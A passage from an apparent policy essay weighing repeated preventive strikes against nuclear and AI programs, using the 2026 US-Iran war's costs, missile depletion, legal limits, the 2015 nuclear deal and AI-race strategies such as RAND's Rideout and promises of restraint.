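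*US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026) gives a breakdown from late October. Replacing munitions accounted for more than $29 billion, and replacing drones, other aircraft and equipment for more than $6 billion. The total had risen by more than a quarter, or at least $9 billion, in the roughly three months since the Pentagon's July estimate. This increase came long after the main bombing campaign had stopped, though some of it may come from better accounting. The naval blockade of Iran alone costs about $32.5 million a day, or $12 billion a year.

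A shortage of weapons may limit the policy before money does. JINSA (2026), a Washington research group focused on Israeli and American security, estimates how many Patriot and THAAD missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, and Tomahawk and JASSM missiles, which attack targets on the ground, American forces fired. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* compares such use with production.

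| Missile | Number used | Recent yearly supply | Years of supply used | Stock back to prewar level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | 1,200 | About 325 for US forces | 3.7 | 2029 or later |
| THAAD | 200 | 96 | 2.1 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | 850 | Under 200 | More than 4 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | 1,100 | About 500 | 2.2 | Within about a year |

These estimates date from before or shortly after the fighting resumed in July. The United States later had fewer than 1,000 Patriot missiles left, about a third of its prewar stock, according to a CSIS analysis reported by Army Times. Seapower (2026) reports that by early August the United States had also fired nearly all the Army's ballistic missiles available for the campaign.

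Eight months passed between the June 2025 strikes and the second campaign. To fight a campaign like the second one every eight months, the United States would need 1,800 Patriots a year, more than five times its recent supply. With that supply, it could fight such a campaign only about once every four years. But American intelligence estimated that the June 2025 strikes caused a delay of roughly six months. A limited strike that drew a tenth as much fire would use 120 Patriots, which the United States could replace in less than five months.

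Congress can't quickly fix the shortage with money. Tomahawks ordered in the 2027 budget will start arriving in March 2030. Until then, the United States will have fewer missiles for a war with China, Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Strikes on Chinese data centers would use many of the same weapons.

### Separating the strikes from the war

The full $48.3 billion overstates the cost of a repeated-strike policy, because American leaders were also trying to bring down Iran's government. But the policy's cost includes the interceptors the attacker needs when the target fires back, as well as the bombs dropped on nuclear sites. Even the short American operation of June 2025 used up a significant number of THAAD interceptors.

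The cost of each strike should therefore include the attacker's defense and the expected cost of a wider war. Suppose that the attack and the defense together cost $3 billion, and that each strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that costs the military $48 billion. The expected cost of a strike is then $5.4 billion. If the war would also cost the attacker's economy $200 billion, the expected cost rises to $15.4 billion. With one strike every two years, the endless series costs about $160 billion under the formula given earlier, compared with $31 billion if the assessor ignores the risk of war.

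Much of the economic harm in 2026 came from Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply. Fuel prices and inflation rose, and growth slowed. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, so each $10 increase per barrel costs buyers about $1 billion a day. At that rate, buyers would pay as much extra in seven weeks as the Pentagon has spent on the war. Part of that extra money goes to oil producers, including American ones, so the total overstates the world's loss. The June 2025 strikes caused no comparable disruption, because Iran left the strait open.

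Deaths also depend on how widely the attacker strikes. The bombing of Osirak killed 11 people. In June 2025, Israel attacked commanders and scientists in residential parts of Tehran as well as nuclear sites. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The 2026 war has killed or injured thousands of civilians and soldiers across the region. A proposal should therefore estimate civilian deaths separately for each type of target. Data centers employ few people, for example, but cutting off their electricity could also cut off power to homes and hospitals.

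### Whether a government can keep going

The war was unpopular in the United States, and ABC News reports that it contributed to severe Republican losses in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Democrats will control Congress from January. President Trump had promised to pause attacks before the vote. He did not fully keep the promise, but Iran learned from it when a new attack would be most awkward for him. A rival could plan its rebuilding around such periods. If an AI program's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that compute almost doubles during a three-month pause in attacks.

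American presidents have considerable freedom to continue limited strikes. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. But as Patell and Guest recount in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under the law. The Trump administration also said it needed no approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran.

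No president can make a successor continue the strikes. Forward bases and promises to allies make the policy harder to abandon, but a new president can still decline to give the order. If each new administration has a 70 percent chance of continuing the strikes, the policy has only about a 34 percent chance of lasting through three changes of administration.

This doubt also weakens deterrence before any election. In the earlier example of a target close to a threshold, the attacker needed at least an 83 percent chance of a successful strike in each period to deter the target from building. A target that believes the next administration has a 70 percent chance of striking would therefore build even if the attacker had perfect intelligence and never missed.

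Israel may have more domestic support for repeated strikes, but its plans for repeated strikes on Iran depend on decisions in Washington. In The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel's 'mowing the grass' strategy brought us here*, Ezra Taylor argues that Israel spent decades building up its military while neglecting diplomacy, and that Trump was unwilling to fight an endless and economically damaging war. Taylor thinks Israel could have built a coalition against Iran from the many countries that Tehran had harmed. That may be optimistic, since several of those countries also had disputes with Israel.

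### Whether the law allows it

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a right to act just before an attack. They usually cite a standard that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. It requires the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

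Israel claimed self-defense after bombing Osirak in 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, but it called on Israel to refrain from any such acts in future "or threats thereof", which is a problem for any government that announces a policy of striking again.

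The best-known argument for a wider right comes from the 2002 US National Security Strategy. *Preemptive and Preventive War* (Barnes and Stoll, 2007) quotes its call to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without visible preparation. Some lawyers similarly argue that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off.

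Barnes and Stoll explain why other governments may remain unconvinced. If there is a 60 percent chance that a state is developing a weapon and a 30 percent chance that it would use the finished weapon against the United States or its interests, the chance of both is only 18 percent.

A standing policy fits these tests badly:

- **Imminence:** the attacker strikes when the program recovers, well before the target could use what it is building.
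- **Last opportunity:** an attacker that expects to be able to strike again next year can hardly call this year's strike its last chance. The claim is plausible only for a strike just before the threshold, and an attacker that keeps a safety margin will strike earlier.
- **A continuing war:** a government can argue that each strike belongs to an armed conflict that never ended. This is the closest fit for Israel and Iran, but it requires the attacker to accept a permanent state of war.
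- **Security Council approval:** the Council could authorize strikes, but the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

Strikes that respond to new attacks, such as some of the American strikes of 2026, are easier to justify if they are necessary and proportionate, but they are also the least related to a program's recovery.

The legal case against an AI program would be even weaker. Iraq and Iran had both promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but no treaty forbids countries from building AGI.

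Governments do break these rules, and Israel faced no sanctions for bombing Osirak. But Barnes and Stoll consider a lack of foreign support a serious drawback when an attacker will need that support later, and a government planning repeated strikes will need foreign bases, overflight rights and intelligence for each one.

### What the time gained is for

A delay has lasting value only if something can happen in that time to make further strikes unnecessary. That could be an agreement with inspections, a change of government, a defense that makes the threat tolerable, or a decision to live with the program.

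Strikes leave more time for these endings but can make some of them less likely. Suppose a program is five years from its threshold and each year there is a 10 percent chance of a settlement. The chance of a settlement before the threshold is then 41 percent. If a strike adds two years but halves the yearly chance, the chance of a settlement before the threshold falls to 30 percent. The strike would have to add more than five years to bring it back to 41 percent. An assessor should therefore ask the proposal's supporters which ending they expect and how the strikes would affect its chances.

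### The 2015 agreement as a comparison

The best available comparison with the later strikes is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out or diluted about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. It agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

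| | 2015 agreement | June 2025 strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time Iran needed beforehand | 2 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Time Iran needed afterward | About 12 months | About 9 to 12 months |
| Enriched uranium | Nearly all removed or diluted | Not removed, and now unverified |
| Inspectors | Regular access to the enrichment plants | No access to the damaged plants |
| How long the limits or damage lasted | About three and a half years | About a year and a half so far |
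| What the other side gave up or suffered | Sanctions relief for Iran | Deaths, missile attacks and the loss of inspections |

The times are not exactly comparable, because the 2015 figures are for producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb and the 2025 figures are for building the bomb. Even so, the agreement gained, on paper, at least as much time as the strikes did, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying.

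Opponents of the agreement had serious objections. It did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and sanctions relief gave the government money it could spend on both. Iran could also expand enrichment when the limits began to expire, some after ten years and others after 15. Like a strike, the agreement mainly delayed the program, but Iran had consented to the limits and could be held to them without another attack.

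The agreement did not last as long as either side had planned. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. By early 2023, an American defense official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. Repeated strikes are unreliable because a government cannot bind its successors, and the agreement, which was the alternative to strikes, failed for the same reason.

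The negotiators had protected the agreement better against Iranian cheating. As Patell and Guest describe, any participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could veto their return. The sanctions came back as designed in September 2025, but Iran still did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

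Supporters of strikes can fairly reply that Iran negotiated before 2015 partly because it feared an attack. That supports having the ability to strike and offering not to use it. It gives less support to a policy of continuing to strike whatever the target agrees to.

### The other three endings

**A change of government** can end a program, but neither a strike nor the fall of a ruler guarantees it. Syria's new leaders agreed to cooperate with nuclear inspectors after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, but Israel's bombing of the reactor 17 years earlier did not cause his fall. Iran's government survived the killing of its supreme leader. A new Iranian government might also keep the nuclear program, which began under the Shah, before the Islamic Republic. An attacker could invade and install a government of its choice, but Barnes and Stoll cite Iraq after 2003 as a warning of how much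 that can cost.

**A defense that makes the threat tolerable** is more realistic against conventional missiles than against nuclear ones. American and allied interceptors stopped most of the Iranian missiles they engaged in 2026, but each Patriot interceptor costs about $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal, so 1,200 of them cost about $4.7 billion. Against ten nuclear warheads, a defense that stops each one with 90 percent probability has only a 35 percent chance of stopping them all.

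**Acceptance** usually means deterring a rival from using what it has built. Early in the Cold War, the United States discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union and decided against it. Barnes and Stoll list the reasons historians have given: presidents disliked the idea and feared the world's reaction, the United States had too few atomic bombs, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe, and there were other ways to contain Soviet power. Acceptance left both countries exposed to nuclear war for decades, with some close calls. But it required neither strikes nor exact knowledge of how far the Soviet program had advanced.

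### Endings for an AI program

An inspection agreement would be harder to design for AI than for uranium. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to avoid losing access to profitable markets. Being able to tell the systems apart would help governments limit military uses of AI, but a government that fears superintelligence itself would still need to know what the civilian systems can do.

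In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry able to survive an attack and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals build them. They aim for the country to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Frelinger and Mueller start their case by questioning the assumptions behind an all-out race. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the strategy, lists five: the United States gets to AGI first, it benefits quickly, no rival attacks in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and the disruption to society is manageable. If each assumption has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 33 percent.

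The critique also makes several objections to Rideout:

- The strategy assumes that intelligence agencies can spot dangerous uses of AI in time, although Frelinger and Mueller doubt that they can tell when a rival is close to AGI.
- Dispersing and protecting data centers would take money and engineers away from development.
- China might see stronger defenses as preparation for an attack.
- AI that rapidly improves itself could give the leader an advantage that no amount of resilience would offset.

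The objection about lost development seems weak at current growth rates. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer that permanently gave up 20 percent of its compute to make the rest safer would fall only about a month behind.

Rapid self-improvement is the more serious problem. Michael Mazarr, who proposes a similar strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and expects its practical benefits to take years. That would leave time to adapt. But at the 15-fold rate, a country six months behind has only about a quarter of the leader's effective compute, so the gap in capabilities could become large even if both keep advancing. James Fearon is more hopeful about what a lagging country could still defend. He guesses that AGI would favor defenders in conventional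 war, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to better targeting.

A repeated-strike policy has the same problem, because a sudden leap would leave the attacker too little time to respond. Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, there is no reliable way to stop the rival, and Rideout should be compared with a few partial strikes followed by retaliation.

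### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest consider the reverse case, in which the United States leads and promises not to overrun a rival in order to dissuade it from attacking.

In a simplified version of their model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not:

1. The leader makes a promise that it would pay a penalty, m, for breaking.
2. The rival decides whether to start a preventive war.
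3. If there is no war, the leader gains a dominant position and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader would gain V by doing so.

An aggressive leader keeps its promise only if m, the reputational damage from breaking it, is at least as large as V, the value of dominance. If V is 100 and m is 30, it will make the promise and later break it. Paying a large sum at the start doesn't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, and would pay too.

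The United States could raise the penalty for breaking its promise by keeping many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the promise were broken, and using them remotely. This would give the rival some of the protection it might otherwise seek through strikes. But if the United States became powerful enough, it might take the chips back by force, and even a large penalty could become trivial once AI had made the country much richer.

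The promise does not have to be perfect if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a dominant position. Suppose, as in the earlier example of false alarms, that the rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If it is sure that the United States will gain a dominant position, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of American aggression below 20 percent. If it sees a 60 percent chance that such a position is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then reach it, it will hold back as long as it puts the chance of aggression below about 56 percent.

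Patell and Guest acknowledge that a government's intentions may change with its leaders, or because it has become so powerful. They add that the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries, but a rival would struggle to verify this or to rule out a secret system without the restriction. Some signals could even cause alarm, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are close. A game model published by RAND gives another reason for doubt, since it suggests that states will continue to have an incentive to speed up AI development.

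Patell and Guest answer the charge that restraint is a concession to adversaries by arguing that the United States would benefit from avoiding a costly war. This is persuasive for a leading country that fears being attacked. It does not address how the United States should respond to a Chinese lead, because the promise of restraint would then have to come from Beijing. Patell and Guest leave mutual commitments for future research.

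Both inspections and promises of restraint need better verification tools. One proposal, to build limits on the use of AI chips into the hardware, might take several years to develop. If it took four years, and each strike delayed a rival's program by ten months, an attacker would need about five strikes to delay the program until the tools were ready. If each strike carried a 5 percent risk of major escalation, the chance of at least one major escalation in that time would be about 23 percent. The rival would still have to agree to install the tools.
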